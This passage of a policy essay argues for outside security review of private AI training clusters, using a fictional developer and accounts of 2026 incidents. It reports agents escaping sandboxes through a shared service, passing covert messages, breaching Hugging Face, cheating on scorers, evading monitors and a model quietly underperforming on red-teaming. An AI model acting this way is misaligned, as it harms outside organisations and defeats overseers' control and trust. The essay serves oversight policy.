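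The government replaced the policy in July 2024. Young (2024), in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, stated that the programme aims to protect federal systems and information even when the agency that owns them lacks "complete control" over them. The new policy has no footnote about private clouds in federal buildings, and it shifts the emphasis from where the machines are to who shares and controls them. It excludes systems that run on a cloud platform for a single agency's operations, provided the agency does not offer them as a shared service or they do not divide security duties with a provider. The programme's director can make exceptions to these exclusions with approval from the White House budget office.

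An agency's private cloud is a weak comparison for AI training. FedRAMP protects the agency's own information, and the agency is the main victim if its private cloud fails. If a thief copies a powerful model's weights, or the model breaks into another company's systems, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the developer's security. The developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its investment, but less reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits others.

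Having no other customers on a cluster also removes only one of several threats. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes security standards for the US government, published draft guidance on AI data centres in 2026. According to a summary on Mondaq, the draft lists threats from other tenants, insiders, suppliers and compromised firmware (the software built into hardware). It also warns that attackers could intercept traffic when a training run spans several data centres. A developer can own all of those data centres and still connect them over public networks. The draft is voluntary for private companies and doesn't specify who should check them. Still, its list suggests that a reviewer of a private cluster could skip the tests of separation between tenants but would still have the other threats to check.

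### Models that no member of the public can use

A model on an internal server can't help a stranger plan an attack or give a patient bad advice. Product rules generally apply when a company offers something to others, because that is when it exposes them to risk. Developers also abandon many of the models they train, and reviewing those too would waste reviewers' time. On this view, a careful review shortly before release protects the public at the right moment.

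This is persuasive about misuse by customers and much less so about security, because theft and containment failures can both happen before release. A stolen copy might even lack the safeguards that its developer planned to add before selling it. (A related claim, that a cluster with no internet connection needs no outside review, depends on someone confirming that there is no connection.)

Kwon and Casper add that if a company uses an unreleased model to write code and design experiments for its successor, mistakes or hidden faults could carry over into a public model that millions of people later use. They offer this as an argument about accountability and don't measure how often it happens, but the point about theft doesn't depend on it.

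The rest of the objection is about timing, and it is reasonable for public transparency reports, which can wait until the public can use the model. But the machines that hold the model's weights need to be reviewed before then.

### Cost and delay

Leaving a large cluster idle is expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples costs $4.8 million a day. If reviewers stopped a run for a week, the developer would lose about $34 million in computing time, and a competitor might reach the same result first. Maintaining a compliance system also costs money. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on preventing financial crime.

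Most of that spending reflects the number of banks and customers involved, but very few companies train models at the largest scale. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a handful of customers and providers, most of them wealthy. A review also doesn't usually require stopping the chips, since an auditor can read access records and interview engineers while training continues. At $2 per chip-hour, a 90-day run on the same cluster costs $432 million. A hypothetical $2 million review would add less than half a percent to that cost.

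The objection is much stronger against some designs than others. A rule that required official approval before each run or software change could constantly delay research. A duty with no size threshold would apply to university groups and start-ups for which even a modest audit is a serious expense. Kwon and Casper also worry that badly drawn boundaries would burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. These are good reasons for a high threshold and for reviews that run alongside training, but not for giving a developer with its own data centre lighter duties than a competitor of the same size that rents.

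### Reviewers as a source of leaks

Secrecy is the strongest of the four objections. Every reviewer with real access becomes another insider, and RAND's experts already considered insiders a significant source of risk. A reviewer might work for several competing laboratories and remember one's training technique while talking to another. Attackers could also target the auditor's files, and a small audit firm with ordinary laptops may be easier to attack than the developer. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets, which could reach competitors through leaks, public-records laws or a breach at the regulator.

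Other industries handle the same problem without exempting private sites. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work inside nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies give regulators detailed trial plans before and during testing. Illinois has limited one route to public disclosure by exempting certain information about AI developers from its freedom of information law, according to LegiScan's summary. Reviewers can also do much of their work without a copy of the model weights, because a list of who can read them is often more useful.

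How much risk outside reviewers add depends on how well the developer already protects its secrets. If several hundred employees can copy a checkpoint, five carefully vetted reviewers add little. Kwon and Casper doubt that competition will push companies to protect internal models properly, because isolated networks, staff monitoring and checks on suppliers cost money and slow the work. A developer may well have excellent controls, but outsiders would need a review to know that.

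Secrecy justifies strict limits on who reviews a cluster and what they may take away, and it supports having reviewers view sensitive records securely on the developer's premises. A legislature could also reasonably delay review until reviewers can protect what they see. Kwon and Casper point out that trusted intermediaries need secure facilities and staff who understand the technology, and both take time to assemble. Illinois's long lead time before its first audits gives reviewers some time to prepare. But a permanent exemption would remove much of the reason for anyone to build those facilities and hire those staff.

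## How a large training run can fall outside review

The effect of an exemption or gap depends on where a developer does its work. Larkspur, a fictional developer, builds and tests one model in three places. It pretrains the model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a data centre it owns, then adds 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning on a leased cloud. It also sends a checkpoint to a contractor, which tests the model on its own machines. Larkspur's staff use the finished model for research, and the company has no plans to release it.

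With the chips from the earlier examples, pretraining would take about 87 days on 100,000 chips, and the reinforcement learning would take about 72 days on 20,000 leased chips. Total training compute is 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The contractor's tests don't add to that total because they don't change the weights.

### One model under four rules

The table applies four simplified rules to Larkspur. Each starts from a different idea of what makes a training environment worth reviewing.

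| What the rule covers | Larkspur's data centre | Leased cloud | Contractor's machines | Share of training compute covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or leased clouds | No | Yes | No | 14% |
| Models, from release onwards | No | No | No | None while the model stays internal |
| Single runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Yes | Only if later training counts towards the total | No | 86%, or 100% if later training counts |
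| Every place that holds the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The cloud rule covers more than 14% of the risk, because the leased cloud holds a complete copy of the weights and, by the end of reinforcement learning, the most capable version. It is also where the model has tools, so a reviewer there could examine the part of training most likely to produce a containment failure. But a thief could target the data centre or the contractor instead, and no outsider would have checked either.

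The release rule does not apply while Larkspur keeps the model to itself. Public pressure to join the voluntary federal testing programme may not help much either, because it is strongest on a company about to launch a product. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that the programme could become close to mandatory in practice, since companies that refuse risk reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny. Larkspur would face more legal uncertainty in Europe. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover models used internally, along with the objections to them.

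Larkspur's reinforcement learning uses only half the compute threshold in the single-run rule, so it escapes review unless the rule counts it together with pretraining. California's vetoed SB 1047 could have covered it through a separate threshold for fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reports that legislators added that threshold after introducing the bill. At $2 per chip-hour, Larkspur's reinforcement learning would cost about $69 million, and it would have met that threshold's compute and cost conditions if it counted as fine-tuning.

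Requiring review wherever there is a copy of the weights would cover all three environments, including a contractor that may have only a few servers. This rule would deal well with theft, but it could miss machines from which a model might escape, because during reinforcement learning the model often runs commands on small machines that hold no weights. The rule should therefore also cover any machine the model can operate.

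### How developers might respond

Larkspur could easily avoid the cloud rule by doing the reinforcement learning on its own 100,000 chips. This would take about two weeks at the same utilisation, and no outsider would then review any of the training. The main drawback would be a two-week delay to the cluster's next scheduled work.

Larkspur would be more likely to move to protect its techniques, or because it feared what the reviewer might find, than to avoid the price of a review. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous review could cost several million dollars a year. Even the deeper audit would add little to the cost of a $69 million run.

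A start-up without a data centre couldn't respond this way. Heim and colleagues explain that developers often lease computing power because large facilities have high upfront costs and big providers benefit from economies of scale. A cloud-only rule would therefore mostly burden companies that can't afford their own machines, while the richest developers could avoid it.

The release rule gives Larkspur a reason to use the model internally and delay selling it. The delay would cost it revenue, but a model that speeds up research might be worth more inside the company than on the market. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what AI companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and only 20% expected public release.

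One participant described how a company might keep its large base model private and distil it into cheaper models for customers. Releasing the large model would be uneconomical, and competitors could use its answers to train their own. If Larkspur did this, a release rule might lead to a careful review of the small model and none of the large one. The interviewees also described pressures against keeping models private, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about new capabilities. The interviewees were a small group, but their expectations show that a company could have good reasons to keep a model internal even if no rule depended on release.

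A threshold for single runs encourages a developer to divide its training into smaller stages, unless the rule adds them together.

If the rule applies to the weights, Larkspur can't avoid review by buying machines, withholding the model or dividing the run. It might still try to move the work to another company or country. Suppose an affiliate owned the data centre and trained the model, while Larkspur paid the bills and used the results. If the law imposed duties on "the developer" and judged each company separately, the affiliate might have too little revenue to be covered. Legislators can close most of this gap by treating affiliates as one company.

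Moving abroad is harder to prevent. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, customers and computing companies may move to places with weaker oversight. Large providers already have data centres in many countries, and developers can use them remotely. The same problem can arise between American states. Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Because of the words "in part", the Act might cover Larkspur's model if even a few of its researchers used it from an office in Manhattan.

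Even when a rule applies abroad, a reviewer may not be able to get access. Brundage and colleagues cite China's Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies to store "important data" locally and get government approval to transfer it out of the country. A foreign auditor might therefore be unable to examine records remotely. A law could require the developer to secure the auditor's access before sending weights abroad, although this would rule out some useful sites.

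### Avoidance and ordinary business decisions

There is no publicly documented case of an AI developer moving a training run, withholding a model or using an affiliate to escape an outside security review. Kwon and Casper predict that companies will organise their work to preserve the commercial advantages of internal AI under regulation, but they give no example. OpenAI's internal-only research model played a large part in the Hugging Face break-in, but that doesn't show that OpenAI kept it internal to avoid a rule.

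The lack of cases is only weak evidence that avoidance won't happen. The first compulsory audits, in Illinois, don't start until 2028, so developers have had little to avoid. Companies also tend to keep their reasons for choosing a site or postponing a launch in private documents.

Each choice that would help Larkspur avoid review can also have an ordinary business reason. A company with steady demand for computing may save money by owning its chips. It may keep a model internal because the model is too expensive to serve to customers, and it may create a subsidiary to finance a building or manage its power supply. For example, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over gas turbines that power a data centre near Memphis, according to Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became A National Security Liability*. The case concerns air pollution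 and is not evidence that xAI used a subsidiary to avoid a security review.

The US Justice Department has argued in the case that national security supports letting the turbines run without interference from a citizens' lawsuit. Environmental lawyers call the argument unprecedented. If courts accepted it, a developer might try a similar argument against outside reviewers.

The timing of Larkspur's move would provide some evidence of its motive. If it broke a cloud contract and paid a penalty a month after a cloud rule passed, that would suggest it moved to avoid the rule. If it had planned the move two years earlier, the rule probably had little to do with it. But regulators shouldn't have to prove motive to decide whether a cluster needs a review. The weights are equally exposed whether a company chose the site to save money or to avoid an auditor, so it makes more sense to correct the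 rule's scope.

### A full inventory with sampling

A law could require Larkspur to list every environment that holds the model's weights or lets the model run commands, with its owner, location and dates of use. The auditor, not Larkspur, would choose which ones to inspect. The list needs to be broad because, as Brundage and colleagues show, a developer may have many checkpoints, test versions for partners, models adapted for particular customers, and copies of weights in a customer's data centre.

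Sampling saves a lot of work but can easily miss an isolated problem. Suppose Larkspur lists 40 environments and the auditor picks ten at random. If four have a serious weakness, the auditor has about a 30% chance of missing all of them. If only one does, the chance of missing it is 75%. The auditor should therefore always inspect the few environments that hold the most capable weights and randomly sample the rest.

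The inventory should be fairly cheap for the largest developers, since the EU's Code of Practice already calls for signatories to track their weights. The inspections would cost more, probably at least $1 million if they resembled Brundage and colleagues' deeper audit. An auditor at that level still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. If Larkspur left an environment off the inventory, inspectors sampling from the inventory couldn't find it.

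Developers would probably object that the inventory would show thieves where to find the weights. That concern is reasonable, so the auditor should read the inventory on Larkspur's premises. The inventory would also go out of date quickly, so Larkspur would need to update it whenever it copied the weights to a new environment.

### Exemptions that expire or carry conditions

Legislators could leave room for early research by exempting an internal model for a limited time. Larkspur's exemption might end 90 days after pretraining, or sooner if staff used the model to write code for its successor or connected it to an outside network. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and the same principle suits exemptions. They also mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly when a threshold covers a company that poses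 little risk. An expiry date would limit the damage if a regulator wrongly granted an exemption.

One of the conditions could be a cap on the computing power used to run a model, as Kwon and Casper discuss. This would limit how long an unreviewed model stayed exposed, but one short session on a badly isolated machine could do more harm than months of careful use.

The main drawback is the administrative work. Larkspur would have to record how staff used the model, and the regulator would need people who could tell when a condition no longer held. If a condition depended on test results, Larkspur could train the model to stay below the limit, so it is useful to also set a fixed end date.

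Larkspur might also object that it can't plan a data centre around an exemption that could lapse halfway through a run. That would be a serious problem only if the run had to stop when the exemption lapsed, rather than continue during a review.

### Notice when a large run is exempt

A rule could require developers to notify a regulator when they rely on an exemption for a large run. The notice would give the expected training compute, the location and owner of the machines, the exemption claimed and the date it ends. The EU's AI Act is a partial precedent. As the law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains, a provider must notify the Commission of a model that meets the compute threshold even if it plans to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission therefore learns about the model whether or not it accepts the argument.

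New York's registration system identifies developers but not their internal models. A notice about a particular run would fill that gap, so officials would know what to ask about.

This remedy takes the least extra work of the four, because a developer already has to plan the computing power and site for a run of this size. The regulator would need secure storage and enough staff to read the notices. Developers might reasonably worry that dates and compute figures would reveal their plans to competitors, so the notices should be confidential.

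A stronger objection is that a notice doesn't itself improve security, and a dishonest company could omit important facts or not file one. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with a company's revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, but both penalties depend on someone discovering the violation. Even so, requiring notice would be a good first step. If several developers moved training into exempt facilities soon after a rule took effect, the notices would give regulators some of the evidence about avoidance they now lack.

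### Lighter review for small clusters

A full review of every small cluster would be expensive and often pointless. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups may decide not to launch products if they can't manage even a basic audit. A law could instead require a short security checklist and occasional spot checks for clusters with little computing power. This fits Pistillo and colleagues' advice to treat a compute threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny.

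The usual objection to a size limit is that developers could combine many small clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments might restrain dangerous AI training, warns that advances in distributed training could let developers build a catastrophically dangerous model this way, with each cluster small enough to be permitted. Governments could lower the limit, but that would make tracking computing power harder and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, though a skilled developer might disguise them. A third option is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters.

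Larkspur's contractor poses a more immediate problem because its servers, which could never pretrain the model, hold all the weights and would be as useful to a thief as the data centre. Eligibility for lighter review should therefore depend on what a cluster holds as well as its size. A small cluster with an ordinary model could use the checklist, but one with a leading model's weights would need a proper inspection of access and network controls.

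That inspection could cost more than the contractor earns from the test. Larkspur could pay for it or let the contractor work on machines that an auditor has already reviewed. The second option is cheaper and leaves one fewer copy of the weights to protect, but Larkspur would then control the machines on which outsiders test its model. They would need their own record of the tests and a guarantee that Larkspur couldn't change the setup without telling the contractor.

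## What the 2026 incidents showed about private training environments

Between May and October 2026, OpenAI twice relied on closed environments that turned out to be open, and it then published a good deal about what had gone wrong. Its experience is the best available evidence on an objection that a developer could raise to all of these proposals. The objection is that if a training environment is closed, so that the model can't reach the internet and outsiders can't reach the model, a review would add cost and a risk of leaks without finding anything.

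### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models acted through sandboxes, virtual computers that should have kept their actions away from the outside world. Schneier (2026) notes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that OpenAI ran the tests without the safety filters that would stop a model from attacking anything. OpenAI had a good reason, since a model that refuses to attack can't show how well it attacks, but this left isolation as almost the only protection.

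OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that isolation had already failed two months earlier, during training. In May the company began reinforcement learning runs for research models that it did not plan to release. On 12 May an agent (a copy of a model that uses tools to work on a task) left a note for other agents in a shared internal service that the sandboxes used to install software. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service. By 26 June agents had administrator rights on the service, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage.

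An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Security staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. From 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which it did not name.

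Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after agents had turned to the company's internal network. OpenAI staff connected the two events the next day, 55 days after the first unintended internet connection.

OpenAI had taken some care over security. It had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. It also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made the comparison.

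An outside reviewer might well have missed the unknown flaws too, but would have had a better chance of noticing that nobody was monitoring the tests and that supposedly sealed machines could reach a service with its own internet connection. A reviewer can find both problems with a list of monitored systems and a network diagram, without rare technical skill. Almost any review of containment should check for both, although it is easier to pick the right questions in hindsight.

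The breach also strengthens the case for reviewing training as well as testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the tools they needed were missing or broken. They were sometimes rewarded after doing so, which can reinforce the behaviour. The habit may have started in training, and a reviewer who looked only at the July tests would have missed this.

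The sandboxes were virtual computers in the cloud, so they may not strictly count as private infrastructure. But OpenAI configured and ran the software that failed, and the same faults could have occurred in a data centre it owned. A cloud company that counted chip-hours would probably have seen nothing unusual.

### What outside investigators examined

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, released a separate report the same day, based on the six-day visit that Goyal and colleagues describe.

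METR's report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for ready-made solutions, which it calls a primary driver. But it adds that most agents already had the correct answer by cheating and carried on because they expected the scorer to check their method too, which OpenAI's version did not do.

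The difference affects the remedy. A developer worried about stolen answers would keep them off the internet, but that would do little to stop a model from searching for details of its scorer. OpenAI's figures suggest that unsolved tasks may also have been a cause, which fits both accounts. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. A reviewer could reasonably ask what a model is supposed to do when it can't finish a task, and whether training rewards it for stopping.

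METR and Redwood investigated the models' behaviour. The closest thing to an outside check on security came from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. This corroboration is useful, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, and the resulting technical report is OpenAI's.

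The same two non-profits also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site, and their company-issued devices never left the premises.

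METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including ways for agents to avoid it. For agents that ran inside the company on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, it estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic fell within the monitoring system's reach, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's own post on the breach had said that it monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding agent usage before July. The two statements don't measure quite the same thing, but METR's estimate is much more useful to a regulator because it puts the share of traffic outside the system at 6% to 25%.

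OpenAI received a 61-page report from this review, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. It is reasonable to withhold details of a flaw that attackers could use, but readers of the summary can't tell whether a redaction protects users or spares the company embarrassment. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

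### The September incident

OpenAI's response to the July breach went well beyond repairing one service. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy, along with stronger isolation and wider monitoring. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

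The company also removed live internet access from frontier training and replaced it with what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web in which models can practise browsing and using applications. On 20 September a research model in training got out of this environment through a network misconfiguration and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

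In some ways this failure is more informative about self-assurance than the July breach. OpenAI had just spent two months strengthening its defences, with senior staff and the press watching, and a configuration error still got through. But the consequences were much smaller. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* describes the access as brief and limited, and the new controls may be part of the reason.

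During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environment. It had already cut many outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI wrote in a post, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages between tasks that should have been separate.

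OpenAI said in a statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. So although the environment had many weaknesses, an escape would probably have been difficult or noticeable.

Even with that limit, the findings seriously weaken the claim that isolation makes review unnecessary. People have to log in to a training cluster, systems have to record its activity, and software and data have to be brought in. A "closed" network therefore still has a few guarded connections, and someone has to check each of them.

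The findings also support the developer's side of the argument, because OpenAI made them without an auditor. Few outside firms have comparable computing power or access to such capable models, so a developer that searches its own systems this hard may find more technical flaws than a visiting team could. But OpenAI searched after two escapes, and a requirement for outside review would give a developer a reason to search before the first one.

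Another weakness of testing by a developer's own agents is that the agents may hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. Engineers can reproduce a flaw that an agent reports, but when it reports nothing, they have to consider whether the environment is secure or the agent didn't try.

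### What rests on OpenAI's word

OpenAI described its new approach in two posts. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) covers offline training, several layers of isolation, and attacks by OpenAI's strongest models on those layers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) extends the account from research to internal use and public release.

The layers include sandboxes with few permissions, virtual machines, and boundaries around networks and cloud accounts, so that one mistake shouldn't open a path to the internet. The November post also describes a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

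OpenAI also wants a safety case for each large training run. Safety cases, which are used in aviation and nuclear power, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour. OpenAI has since started using large-scale attacks by its own agents as part of the evidence for deciding whether training can proceed.

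Outsiders have checked some of what OpenAI says about these matters, but mostly the parts that concern the past.

| OpenAI's account | Outside check |
|---|---|
| What happened in the July breach | CrowdStrike helped validate it, and METR and Redwood studied the models' behaviour |
| How monitoring worked up to 21 July | METR and Redwood examined it and estimated its coverage |
| Repairs to the monitoring system | METR and Redwood said they had not verified them |
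| Offline training and layered isolation | Rests on OpenAI's word |
| Flaws that its testing agents found | Rests on OpenAI's word, though it sent findings to the software vendors |
| The 35-second stop | Rests on OpenAI's word |

METR's new assignment on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could add an outside view of current monitoring, but a security reviewer would still need to examine the training sandbox's isolation. A written safety case would help that reviewer considerably because it would list specific claims to test, such as which services the sandbox can reach.

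Most of what is known about the scale of the problem also comes from OpenAI. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, NDTV reported. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI may dispute both the number and the description, and an outsider would need the company's logs to settle either point.

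None of this suggests that OpenAI's posts are false. The company disclosed embarrassing findings and stopped valuable work. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". That competitive pressure is a reason for outside review, because the executives who judge whether an environment is safe enough to restart also know how much each idle week hurts the company's position. OpenAI says it often has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

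Offline training also covers only part of the time a model is in use inside the company. Once OpenAI approves a model for internal use, staff can connect it to more of the internet, company messages, code and internal systems, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. Reviewers who examined only the offline cluster would learn little about that more exposed setting. OpenAI may also change the rule for training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company plans to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but does not specify those safeguards.

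### Failures in outside testers' environments

Outside organisations also had containment failures in the same months. In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two cases in which such organisations were testing its models with reduced safeguards.

On 25 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing whether models from OpenAI and another developer could break into three simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but did not explicitly tell them what else they could do online. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In those two, the model used real outside accounts and services without permission. It also placed attack code online, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the code had reached anyone.

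AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. This was far quicker than OpenAI's detection of the Hugging Face breach, but AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

The other case involved Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, so a model attacked that website. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused the evaluations and added safeguards.

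Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same testing environment. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Meta disclosed a similar problem, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta involved the same testing vendor.

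A developer could fairly cite these cases against a rule requiring it to send its models to more outside testers. Each tester adds another environment that someone can misconfigure, and a tester that works with several developers can repeat the same mistake with each one's models. Outside testers that run dangerous tests should meet containment standards at least as strict as the developer's, and somebody should check that they do.

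The cases are much weaker evidence against security reviews, because AISI and Irregular were running models rather than inspecting a developer's controls. A person who reads access logs at the developer's office doesn't give a model a new route to the internet. The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring worked this way, with escorted researchers using company devices. Such reviewers could still leak what they learned, but they couldn't have caused an accident like Irregular's.

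Anthropic and OpenAI also depended on an environment that Irregular configured, so a review of either company's own defences would have missed the open connection.

### What a review on one date would have caught

An auditor who visited OpenAI in April 2026, before the first agent left a note, would have found no message board in the logs. The auditor might still have found the shared service's internet connection and the gaps in monitoring. A competent yearly audit has a reasonable chance of catching such faults in design and coverage.

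An auditor visiting on 1 September would have seen an offline environment, new monitoring rules and a company that was taking the problem seriously, and might well have written a favourable report. The escape happened 19 days later. A thorough test during the visit could have exposed the misconfiguration if it already existed, but not if an engineer introduced it afterwards, say on 10 September.

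Engineers constantly change the settings of a large research cluster, so a favourable report can become outdated within days. Frequent automated tests are better at catching new mistakes, and the developer is usually best placed to run them. An outsider can then check whether the tests cover every connection and whether someone acts on the results. In May, a team at OpenAI had already seen unauthorised internet access, but the company kept the runs going.

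## What an outside reviewer can check inside a private cluster

An outside reviewer of a private cluster gets nearly all the evidence from the developer under review. The developer's staff create the reviewer's accounts, export the logs and open the doors. The reviewer can still learn a good deal, but the developer can limit the findings at every step. Suppose that Larkspur, the fictional developer with its own data centre, a leased cloud and a testing contractor, agrees to a review.

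### Agreeing the scope

The review starts with a contract that names the systems, records and questions the reviewer may examine. Larkspur would probably offer the main training system in its data centre, which its best engineers maintain. If the contract excluded the small machines used for reinforcement learning as "research tools", the reviewer could write an accurate, favourable report without inspecting the place where an escape is most likely.

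The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had similar limits. The investigators kept to seven agreed questions and, as Goyal and colleagues point out, could not query the main model involved. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also think auditors should do as financial auditors do and count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

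The contract should also settle how certain the reviewer has to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's statements.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Versions of one system through a programming interface, some internal documents, written statements about training | Undeclared training runs, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
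| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, staff from several teams | Problems outside the samples, undeclared training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, detailed compute records, any process or decision, internal messages about safety and security | Deception that involves compromised monitoring, hardware or several colluding parties |
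| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, sites at short notice | Completely new ways of evading detection |

In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

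An audit at either recommended level would not detect an undeclared training run. An AAL-1 auditor may never see a cluster at all. An AAL-2 auditor receives records of how the company allocated its computing power, but Brundage and colleagues warn that at lower levels, claims about compute use "will likely need to be taken on trust". If Larkspur passes an AAL-2 audit, a regulator should not conclude that the auditor knows about every large run. An AAL-2 audit is more useful for finding careless security, since the auditor can compare written policies with what staff do.

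### Finding every environment

The reviewer next needs a full inventory of Larkspur's training environments. Larkspur writes this list, so it can leave things out, deliberately or not.

The best check is to compare the list with records Larkspur keeps for other reasons. Invoices show how many chips it bought and which clouds it leased. Payments to suppliers would reveal the testing contractor, and a network diagram may show a connection to a building that isn't on the list. A mismatch doesn't prove concealment, because large companies lose track of machines. Larkspur also chooses which invoices to hand over, so the reviewer should ask the chip seller or the cloud company to confirm the totals.

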